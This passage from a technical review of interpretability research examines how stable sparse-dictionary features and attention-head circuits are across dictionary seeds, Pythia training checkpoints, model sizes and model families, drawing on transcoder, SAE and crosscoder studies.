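When $g$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is roughly $g \times u$, which can be strongly positive or strongly negative depending on the sign of $u$. If $g$ and $u$ are similar in magnitude, a strongly positive activation depends on the input mainly through the direction $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and a strongly negative one through $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. Each neuron therefore counts as two units, one for each sign, so the layer's 10,240 neurons give 20,480 units.

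A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder vector is close to one of these directions and whose decoder vector is close to what the same neuron writes. The usual cutoff is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7 for both. In most transcoders, these features form a separate cluster when the similarities are plotted, so the category doesn't depend much on the exact cutoff. Neuron features fire on about a third as many tokens as their neurons.

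The researchers trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in the dictionary seed, with 64 active features per token:

| Features in each transcoder | Shared between seeds | Neuron features | Both | Shared features as a part of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
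| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

In the narrowest transcoders, 94% of neuron features recurred, compared with about 9% of other features. In the widest, 91% of neuron features recurred, compared with about 1% of the others. Making the dictionary 30 times wider only slightly more than doubled the number of shared features. The widest transcoders share 22,000 features, which is close to the number of signed neurons (20,480), but fewer than half of those shared features are neuron features. At every smaller width, neuron features are the majority of shared features.

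The last column shows that even in the narrowest transcoders, about 70% of activations came from features with no close match under the other seed, so an attribution graph could easily consist mostly of such features. Graphs may contain fewer of them because they select features that influence the output. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 38% of the graph nodes for every published transcoder the researchers tested. Neuron features were rarer in early layers, so the early part of a circuit probably changes more when the dictionary is retrained.

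Neuron features also account for most of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP on how small input changes affect the output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder and the neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while the remaining features scored about 0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the arithmetic neuron features' contribution to addition lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

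Part of the seed dependence may come from how the transcoders learn. In the TopK transcoders, the encoder vectors of neuron features ended up unrelated to their random starting values, but the encoder vectors of other features had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting values. Two dictionaries with different starting values will therefore differ in the features that hardly moved. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features that still fired had moved a long way, and the researchers report that a substantial number of the features JumpReLU transcoders share between seeds are not neuron features. The figures in the table may therefore be specific to TopK, and they come from a single layer.

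Using the same dictionary seed at two checkpoints wouldn't solve the problem. Features that hardly moved during training would match because they started in the same place, which could hide a real change in the model. Paulo and Belrose suspect a similar effect in a study that matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, because all of its SAEs started from the same seed.

### Rewriting one seed's graph in another's features

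Li, whose intervention work showed how easily TopK features switch on and off, also directly measured how much of a graph survives. Matching features one at a time doesn't show this. The experiment used SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M at layers 3 and 4, each with 16,384 features and 32 active per token. Six pairs started from different dictionary seeds.

The graph between two neighbouring layers is a matrix of connection strengths:

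$$W = E\,J\,D$$

Here $D$ holds the decoder vectors at the first layer, $E$ holds the encoder vectors at the second, and $J$ describes how the model's second layer responds to a small change in the first. Only $E$ and $D$ depend on the dictionary. If each vector of seed A is a combination of a few vectors of seed B, so that $D_A = D_B M$ and $E_A = N E_B$, then

$$W_A = E_A\,J\,D_A = N\,(E_B\,J\,D_B)\,M = N\,W_B\,M$$

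and A's graph follows exactly from B's. In practice the combinations are approximate, so Li scored how much of A's graph they reproduced. A score of 0.85 means that the squared error is 15% of the graph's squared size.

| Part of A's graph | How Li rewrote it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All features | Each feature matched to at most one in B | 0.22 |
| All features | Combinations of a few features in B | 0.57 |
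| A's active features | Combinations, using any feature in B | 0.85 |
| A's active features | Combinations, using only B's active features | 0.47 |

A single vector from the other seed could fit only 20% of decoder vectors. Combinations of vectors worked much better, which is consistent with different seeds dividing up the same directions differently.

The last row is closest to what researchers do in practice, because an attribution graph contains only active features. The fall from 0.85 to 0.47 comes mostly from features in B that just missed being active. Adding back the tenth of inactive features nearest the TopK cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Many connections that look missing may therefore be present in the other dictionary, just below the cutoff.

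The order of the training data also affects the graph. Li trained two pairs of SAEs that had the same starting point but saw the data in a different order. Restricting the graph to active features lowered their score by 0.34, nearly as much as the 0.38 drop for pairs with different seeds. These graphs all connect neighbouring layers of a small model through SAEs, so a transcoder graph of a whole model could score quite differently.

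### Making comparisons less dependent on the seed

The most direct remedy is to train several dictionaries at each checkpoint and measure how much the circuit varies between them, which gives a noise floor, as with samples of prompts. The cross-layer transcoder that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama 3.2 1B took 17 hours on eight GPUs, so three dictionaries at each of two checkpoints would take about 100 hours on the same hardware. Two per checkpoint would give a rough noise floor, but little idea of how much the floor itself varies.

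Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable SAEs by pooling the features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and briefly training the result on about 2 million tokens. Reconstruction was nearly as good as in an ordinary SAE. The automatic interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, while scores on two tests of targeted interventions fell slightly. The method still requires training the original SAEs, and the final round of training made some features less stable again.

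A different sparsity rule is cheaper because it needs only one run. These are the results for the same GPT-2 layer at similar numbers of active features:

| SAE type | Active features per token | FVU | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 16.7% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 12.4% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 11.6% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
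| TopK | 64 | 10.8% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$. The more stable methods reconstruct less well, so a circuit built with them would probably have larger error nodes. Changing the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little could also reduce instability, but would make reconstruction substantially worse.

Another option is to keep the ordinary dictionaries and compare groups of features, or the subspaces they span. If one dictionary has a general Texas feature and another has three narrower ones, researchers comparing the Texas groups would find the same step in both circuits. This loses detail, and grouping by hand makes the result depend on the researcher's judgement again. Li's combinations are more systematic, but they need a separate fit for each pair of dictionaries and leave most features without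 a one-to-one counterpart to label.

Researchers can also train dictionaries together. Paulo and Belrose cite work by Luke Marks and colleagues, who improved TopK SAEs by training two from different seeds and forcing them to align. Crosscoders apply joint training to different checkpoints or models. But when two dictionaries are trained to agree, their agreement is not independent evidence that the features are real.

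Neurons don't depend on a dictionary seed, and like heads they keep the same index numbers across checkpoints, though not across model sizes. But they miss some specific concepts. For 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security", *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looked for the single unit that best detected each pair. The text that most strongly activated the transcoder feature contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they fired most strongly, but harder to interpret across their full range of activations.

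A compromise is to start a transcoder's encoder vectors at the directions of neurons instead of at random. In a transcoder with 256,000 features, this raised the share of encoder vectors with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%, with little loss in reconstruction quality. It should make dictionaries for neighbouring checkpoints easier to compare, since each feature would start at a neuron with a known index. But as with a common seed, some of the agreement would come from the starting point, so a comparison would still need to test whether the matched features have the same effects in both models.

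## Circuits in the Pythia models over training and across sizes

The main direct evidence on whether circuits stay the same comes from Tigges and colleagues, who searched for component circuits throughout the training of six Pythia models. The study can't show whether the features inside a head or an MLP change.

### Models, checkpoints and tasks

A Pythia model trains on about 300 billion tokens, at 2.1 million tokens per step. Eleven of its 154 checkpoints come from the first 512 steps, and the other 143 come every 1,000 steps. After the first billion tokens, the checkpoints are therefore 2.1 billion tokens apart.

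Tigges and colleagues tested models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four tasks: IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns. They searched for circuits only in models up to 2.8 billion parameters, because searching the two largest would have needed too much computing power. In the pronoun task, the model should prefer "he" to "she" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", and the score is the difference between the two logits. The corrupted prompt has a name of the other gender. The IOI and pronoun tasks had 70 prompts each, and the other two had 200 each.

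At each checkpoint, the researchers used EAP-IG and a binary search between one edge and 5% of the model's edges to find the smallest circuit that met their 80% performance threshold. Binary search is fast, but it is only certain to find the smallest circuit if adding edges never lowers performance. Some edges push towards the wrong answer, so the search may sometimes miss a smaller circuit. The circuits from the earliest checkpoints also mean little, because the threshold is relative to the full model's performance, and the model can barely do the task that early in training.

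### When the models learn the tasks

On each task, all the models except the smallest ended up with about the same score. Once a model began to learn a task, it rarely got much worse at it. Only Pythia-70M clearly declined, losing some of its ability at subject-verb agreement late in training.

Larger models did not always learn sooner. Models learned at roughly the same rate above 70 million parameters on the pronoun task and above 160 million on the greater-than task. On IOI, the models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned more slowly, with curves more like Pythia-160M's. Tigges and colleagues found a similar limit in the Pythia training records for four multiple-choice benchmarks, including ones on science and everyday physics.

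To find out what sets this limit, they looked at when the attention heads that do the work appear.

### What each type of head does

| Type of head | What it does | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Attends to the token just before the current one | Average attention one position back |
| Duplicate-token | Attends to an earlier copy of the current token | Attention to the earlier copy in repeated text |
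| Induction | Attends to whatever followed the current token last time, and raises its logit | Attention to that position in repeated text |
| Successor | Raises the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | Share of items for which the head's weights favour the right successor |
| S-inhibition | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | Change in the name movers' attention after an ablation |
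| Name-mover | Attends to a name and copies it to the output | Share of names that reach the top five logits when the head's weights act on them |
| Copy-suppression | Attends to earlier words that the model already expects, and lowers their logits | Share of the head's effect that remains when only its suppression is left intact |

An induction head repeats patterns from earlier in the text. If "Marie Curie" has already appeared and the current token is "Marie", the head attends to "Curie" and makes it more likely as the next token. The head usually depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks "Curie" as the word that came after "Marie".

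Induction heads are useful in two of the tasks. In "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", an induction head at the second "17" can attend to "32", which brings the start year to the position where the model predicts the end year. In the IOI prompt, an induction head at the second "John" attends to the word after the first "John", which indicates that the name has occurred before.

### When the heads appear

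At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues scored every head in the circuit for each behaviour and added up the scores. In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to do the greater-than task followed immediately. Successor heads appeared at about the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads developed over a similar period, but how quickly and strongly they developed varied more between models.

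These times are close together for models that differ 40-fold in size, and 8 billion tokens is less than 3% of the training run. But the checkpoints are too far apart for a precise comparison. The first ones after step 512 are at about 2.1, 4.2, 6.3 and 8.4 billion tokens, so one model could develop name movers after half as many tokens as another and still be only one or two checkpoints ahead. A head also counts only if it is in the circuit, so it may have existed before the search could find it.

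Tigges and colleagues think these heads probably cause the rise in performance, because the heads contribute most to each task's score and appear as the score rises or just before. If so, the limit on how fast the heads develop may also explain why the largest models don't learn faster. The limit may exist because models learn skills in order of how often they need them to predict the training data. All the Pythia models see the same data, so they would need each skill equally often. They also share a training recipe, so the similar timing could be specific to this family.

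A model's random starting state doesn't seem to have much effect on when attention heads emerge, at least for simple heads in a very small model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared copies of Pythia-14M trained from different model seeds and found that heads attending one token back emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in each. Researchers could extend this check with *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty pre-training runs.

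Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that induction and previous-token heads formed within the first 0.3 to 2% of training in three models with about a billion active parameters, one Pythia model and two from other families. In a run of 300 billion tokens, that would be about 1 to 6 billion tokens, which fits the Pythia results. But training runs differ in length, so heads that form at similar percentages in different families may form after different numbers of tokens.

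### Heads change while performance holds

An attention head can lose a role it has taken on. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4, written (4,6), became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, so it had this role for less than a tenth of training. The successor behavior of the model's main successor head, (5,9), weakened towards the end of training, just as (11,0) began to behave more like a successor head. Performance on the tasks did not fall in either case.

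Earlier studies tracked how heads formed over at most 50 million tokens, about 24 steps of Pythia training, and heads seemed to keep their roles once formed. Neither of these changes would appear in a run that short.

Tigges and colleagues think other heads may compensate for such changes, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but they did not test this.

At most model sizes, successor behaviour as a whole also weakened after its early peak, but greater-than performance didn't. The researchers suggest that fewer heads may have been performing the task, each with a stronger effect on the logits. Alternatively, the MLPs may have taken on more of the task, since they compare the years in GPT-2 small. The head scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

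A list of head numbers from one checkpoint can therefore become outdated. Someone who found head (4,6) at 20 billion tokens and ablated it at 40 billion would not be removing a name mover anymore. A description of what the heads do may stay accurate for longer, and the researchers tested this on IOI.

### The three steps of the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit in Pythia works in three steps. With the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they are:

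1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers' attention away from "John" and towards "Mary".
3. The name movers copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

The copy-suppression heads don't depend on the S-inhibition heads. Both names are already likely at that point, and the copy-suppression heads mostly make the one that occurs more often less likely.

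Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure the expected heads' share of each step, working backwards from the output:

- For the last step, they divided the direct effect of the name movers and copy-suppression heads on the logit difference by the direct effect of all heads.
- For the middle step, they measured how strongly earlier heads affect the output through the name movers, and divided the S-inhibition heads' part by the total. To count as an S-inhibition head, a head had to pass a separate test. Removing its information about position had to lower the logit difference, reduce the name movers' attention to "Mary" and increase their attention to "John".
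- For the first step, they did the same for heads that act through the S-inhibition heads. They counted heads whose induction or duplicate-token scores were above average and checked their attention patterns by hand.

They repeated this at every checkpoint of Pythia-160M after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints of the four larger models, which have up to 2.8 billion parameters. They left out Pythia-70M because it never learns the task. They classified the heads again at each checkpoint.

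The ratios were stable over training in all five models, generally above 50% and above 70% for the circuit's last step. None changed sharply when individual heads gained or lost their roles. The circuit's steps were also much the same across model sizes, except that Pythia-160M, the smallest model, has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. It therefore seems to rely on induction heads alone to detect the repeated name.

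This is good evidence that the outline of the algorithm stays the same through further training and a 17-fold increase in size. But a step with a ratio of 50% gets half its effect from heads that nobody has classified. If the three steps had ratios of 50%, 50% and 70%, and we multiplied them along the path as in an attribution graph, the full chain would account for only about 18% of the heads' direct effect on the logits. The unclassified part could also change during training without changing the ratios much.

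The first step has the weakest evidence, because many heads will have an above-average score and the manual check is hard to reproduce. A comparison with the same number of random heads would show how hard it is to reach 50%. The ratios also leave out the MLPs, and GPT-2 small can't do IOI at all without most of them.

The same steps can happen at different depths in different models. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 12 heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) places GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 and its name movers in layers 9 and 10. In Pythia-160M, head (4,6) was a name mover in layer 4, earlier than any S-inhibition head in GPT-2 small.

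### Are circuits steadier in larger models?

For all four tasks, Tigges and colleagues also measured the Jaccard similarity between a circuit's nodes at each checkpoint and its nodes at earlier checkpoints, giving more weight to recent ones. Larger models tended to have higher similarity with fewer sudden drops, while similarity fluctuated most in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. In the pronoun task, the nodes could still change substantially late in training.

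Nodes joined and left the circuits at every checkpoint, but the circuits gradually became more like the final one. The trend was smoother when the researchers compared edges and weighted them by importance. This suggests that much of the turnover involves parts that matter little to the task.

Some of the turnover may also come from the search itself, but the study does not measure this by repeating the search at the same checkpoint. It also does not compare the similarity scores with those expected by chance, so part of the difference between sizes could arise because the circuits cover different fractions of their models.

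However, when Bayat Makou and colleagues later changed only the prompts for a copying task, the circuits they found shared fewer edges in larger Pythia models than in smaller ones. They compared edges instead of nodes and used a different search method, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. But it means larger models don't have steadier circuits on every measure.

### Do larger models need larger circuits?

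For each task, Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of nodes in the circuit over all checkpoints and correlated the average with model size. The correlation was 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. They take this to mean that larger models spread the same roles over more heads, rather than giving each head a more specialised role.

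Each correlation uses at most six models. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the greater-than result does. For a correlation of 0.72, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. One of the six points is Pythia-70M, which never learns IOI.

Larger models also have more nodes to choose from:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads and MLPs in total |
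|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 54 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 156 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 408 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 144 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 408 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,056 |

The correlation between the number of parameters and the last column is 0.90. If every circuit used the same fraction of its model's nodes, circuit size would also have a correlation of 0.90 with the number of parameters. The reported values are no higher than that, so they don't show that a task needs a larger share of a larger model. Removing a single model, Pythia-2.8B, also lowers the correlation for the last column from 0.90 to 0.53.

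Pythia-1B complicates comparisons of circuit size because it has fewer nodes than the smaller Pythia-160M. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) left it out of a comparison of Pythia sizes, partly because it is shallower than the models just above and below it in size. It is also the only model in the suite trained in the bfloat16 number format. A fairer test of circuit size would divide the number of nodes in each circuit by the number available in the model, and treat width and depth separately.

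The number of nodes also varied a lot during training, with no clear pattern by model or task. In IOI, the circuit could grow or shrink while the three steps stayed the same, so circuit size is a poor guide to whether the algorithm has changed.

### What the study leaves open

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they think it very possible that harder tasks would show different trends. There may be only a few good ways to find the name that isn't repeated, but many ways to plan an answer or solve a long problem. They also studied only one family of models, all with the same architecture and training setup. They considered OLMo, another group's family of open models, but some of its checkpoints were missing at the time.

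The claim that the algorithm stays the same is based only on IOI. For the other three tasks, the study tracks performance, circuit nodes and, for greater-than, the relevant heads, but it doesn't measure the steps between them. The pronoun and agreement circuits rely mainly on MLPs. Each MLP is a single node, so its internal computation could change completely while the circuit stayed the same.

### The same tasks in other model families

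Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token. For each model, Xu picked out heads by where they attend, ablated them as a group, and measured the change in accuracy. These are the results for IOI, in percentage points:

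| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Top five name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Top five S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on nearly every prompt, but a different type of head matters most in each. Xu concludes that researchers can reuse the method on a new model but have to find the circuit from scratch.

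Removing Pythia 1B's name movers made the model slightly better at the task, but this is compatible with the earlier study. Path patching measures a head's direct effect on the output, so it can detect a head's contribution even if other heads would compensate for its loss. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers also did little damage, because backup heads replaced them. Xu also ablated Pythia 1B's name movers and S-inhibition heads together. Accuracy fell by 53 points, and the logit difference went from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name now had a slightly higher logit than the right one. This is what one would expect if both types of head contribute to the answer.

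The S-inhibition heads also mattered in OLMoE, although the table doesn't show it. Ablating them left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. They affect the answer in all three models. The name movers also have some effect in each, though their effect in OLMo is less certain. Removing them there lowered accuracy by 17 points, but removing five random heads from the same layers lowered it by about 10 points on average.

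The first step seems to differ more between model families than the later steps do. Pythia 1B depends heavily on its previous-token heads, which could be supplying information to the induction heads. Yet ablating the induction heads had little effect, possibly because duplicate-token heads can perform the same function. In the two OLMo models, removing the previous-token heads made the answers more accurate. On this evidence, the same types of head recur in the later steps across families, but their importance varies and they may get their input in different ways.

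The greater-than results also vary. All three models get 99.6% of prompts right. Ablating the five heads that attend most selectively to the start year lowered accuracy by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo. In OLMo, the gap between the logits of valid and invalid years still shrank by about 2, so the heads do contribute, but the rest of the model is enough to keep nearly all answers right.

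There are reasons to be cautious about this study. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, compared with 99.3% in the original work by Wang and colleagues, and doesn't explain the difference. Xu also says that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share a main type of head with a similar effect, but previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo 1B and OLMoE on a task about which person lives in which city, with losses of 32 and 38 points. The models differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture, and Xu tested only one finished copy of each, so it's unclear what causes the differences in their results.

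*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found closer agreement between families. In its task, the prompt contains sums whose answers are all one too high, such as "1+1=3", and the model has to continue the pattern. The study first found a circuit with three groups of heads in Gemma-2 9B. All three groups were also present in Llama-2 7B, and the results for Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B were mostly consistent with them. Small differences included an extra head in Llama-2 that fitted none of the groups and a weaker signal from one group in Mistral. These models are much larger than the ones Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits, but they are all of similar size, so the study is better evidence about model families than about scale.

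### Does architecture matter more than size?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that circuits don't necessarily spread out as models grow. It compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models by ablating the most important heads one at a time until 80% of performance is gone.

| Model | Ablations needed for IOI | Ablations needed for induction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 |
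| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 |

Within Pythia, the IOI circuit doesn't become more spread out with size on this measure. This fits with the larger circuits in the earlier study, because the number of heads needed to break a task can differ from the number needed to perform it. The difference between the two families is much clearer than the effect of size. Venkatesh attributes this difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, whereas each head in Pythia has its own.

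The counts make the comparison look more even than it is. In the Qwen models, six or seven heads share each set of keys and values, so disabling one set affects all of those heads. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for IOI is in the first layer (layer 0), where an ablation can damage the processing of the whole prompt. The control ablation used a head from a middle layer, so it doesn't rule out this kind of damage. Xu found that removing any five heads from the first layer of OLMo 1B badly hurt performance on a task about sequences.

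The Pythia models also did poorly on Venkatesh's version of IOI, with logit differences between 0.29 and 0.55, whereas Xu measured 4.00 for Pythia 1B. A circuit may not be typical if the model can barely do the task. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data and tokenizers. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention, Venkatesh adds, would require training matched models with and without it.

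## Following features through pre-training and fine-tuning

A component circuit treats each MLP as a single node, so researchers have to follow features to see changes inside it. Features from separately trained dictionaries are hard to match from one checkpoint to the next. Crosscoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoid this matching by learning one set of features for several checkpoints together.

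### How a crosscoder aligns checkpoints

A crosscoder takes in the activations of several checkpoints on the same token and converts them into a single list of feature activations. From this list, it reconstructs the activations of each checkpoint with a separate decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c} W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\, a^{c}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big) \qquad\qquad \hat{a}^{c}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{c}$$

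Here $a^c(x)$ is the activation vector of checkpoint $c$ at one layer, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that leaves most features at zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all checkpoints, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty grows with $f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^{c} \rVert$, the size of feature $i$'s contribution to the reconstruction of $a^c(x)$.

The length, or norm, of a feature's decoder vector at a checkpoint therefore measures how strongly the feature is present there. If a feature fires on plural nouns but the earliest checkpoint doesn't yet represent plurals, a nonzero decoder vector there would raise both the error and the penalty, so training pushes its norm towards zero. Norms of 0, 0.3, 1 and 0.9 at four checkpoints would mean that a feature appears at the second checkpoint and persists. If the last norm were 0 instead, the feature would have vanished by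 the fourth checkpoint.

Because all checkpoints share the same feature activations, a crosscoder can't directly represent a feature whose meaning gradually changes. If a model first detects every word ending in "s" and later only plural nouns, the crosscoder needs two features, one that weakens during training and one that strengthens. The change then looks like one feature replacing another, even if the model refined a single feature.

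The main limitation of crosscoders for circuit research is that they supply matched features, which can serve as a circuit's nodes at several checkpoints, but not the edges through the MLPs. This is because a crosscoder reconstructs activations, usually at one layer, and doesn't imitate an MLP as a transcoder does.

### When features form and how they turn

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features, and the one for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768.

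Some features were already present in the randomly initialised model. Their norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly declined. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Before then, the model mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow each other, so feature circuits may have little to describe.

The timing of the turning point is approximate because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. The learning rate was also still rising then, and *PolyPythias* places the end of warm-up around step 2,000. A different training schedule might move it.

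Features tended to last once they formed. Most were present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and never disappears would be present in 21 of them, or 66%, so a typical feature probably lasts nearly to the end of training.

The features' directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most decoder vectors turned by almost 90 degrees. They kept turning afterwards, but more slowly, and at the end of training they were still noticeably similar to their directions just after the turning point. A researcher who matches separate dictionaries by cosine similarity could easily mistake a feature that has turned for a new one.

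A feature's decoder vector can turn without changing the circuit. Suppose a feature has decoder vector (1, 0) and a later feature has encoder vector (0.8, 0.6), so their connection is 0.8. If both vectors turn by 90 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the connection is still 0.8. If only the decoder vector turns, the connection falls to 0.6. A crosscoder at one layer shows how the decoder vector turned, but not whether the later feature's encoder vector turned with it.

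Ge and colleagues also found that, in Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which do much the same job as induction heads, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (roughly 20 to 200 billion tokens). Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models. Both results can be right, because one head can copy many kinds of token while a feature may cover only a few. But they suggest that a component circuit can look complete long before the features that pass through it have formed.

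More complex features also tended to peak later. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the correlation between its ratings and the features' peak times was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

The researchers used integrated gradients, as in EAP-IG, to estimate how much each feature contributed to subject-verb agreement, induction and IOI in Pythia-160M. Throughout training, removing a few tens of the top features disrupted each task, and keeping only those features largely restored it.

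In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark phrases like "near the desk", or the end of such phrases, came later, and three of these each became the most important in turn. This resembles the turnover of heads in component circuits. However, the analysis covers features at a single layer and doesn't trace how one leads to another, so it shows that the nodes of the agreement circuit change but not whether the steps between them do.

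### Which features matter for agreement

A feature can be present at two checkpoints but affect the answer at only one, for example because later layers haven't yet learned to use it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured a feature's effect on the task instead of its norm. They first calculate an indirect effect at each checkpoint:

$$\text{IE}_i = m_{\text{without } i} - m_{\text{normal}} \qquad\qquad m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$$

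Suppose the model gives the right verb a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.3, so $m = \log 0.5 = -0.69$. If removing the feature changes these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, then $m = \log 0.8 = -0.22$, and the indirect effect is 0.47. A positive value means the feature helps the model answer correctly. The researchers estimate the effects with integrated gradients instead of removing every feature in turn.

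The relative indirect effect (RelIE) is the share of a feature's total effect that falls on one checkpoint:

$$\text{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

Effects of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 at three checkpoints give shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

The researchers chose checkpoints at which the model's accuracy or its activations changed markedly. For Pythia-1B, these were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Accuracy on agreement rose from near chance at the first to above 90% at 4 billion tokens, then stayed about level. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer, using two or three checkpoints at a time. These features come from the crosscoder for the last three checkpoints:

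| What the feature fires on | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The token "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The important features at early checkpoints often detected particular tokens, while those at later checkpoints more often detected grammatical classes. Of the 100 features with the largest effects, most mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, when accuracy was about the same. But many others mattered almost exclusively at one checkpoint, so the model kept changing how it represents agreement after it had learned the task. OLMo-1B showed a similar shift towards grammatical features, which continued until the end of its training at 3 trillion tokens.

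Because RelIE uses absolute values, it can't distinguish a feature that helps by 0.3 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.3 at another from a feature that helps equally at both. Each gets shares of 0.5 and 0.5. The labels also depend on a person's reading of example texts. The crosscoders reconstructed activations well under three dictionary seeds, but that doesn't guarantee that the seeds produced the same individual features.

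The third model, BLOOM-1B, was trained on several languages. At 6 billion tokens, it often had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages. By 341 billion tokens, the most important agreement features overlapped much more between languages, especially languages in Latin script, even though the model already performed about as well at 55 billion. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones detected punctuation or brackets.

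Bayazit and colleagues leave extending their analysis from features to circuits for future work. Removing a feature shows its total effect through all later routes, so its RelIE score could stay stable even if those routes changed completely.

### Separate training runs

Both crosscoder studies follow one training run of each model. Researchers can use *PolyPythias* to test which changes recur in other runs. It adds 45 runs to the Pythia suite, with nine new seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the way documents are shuffled and packed into batches.

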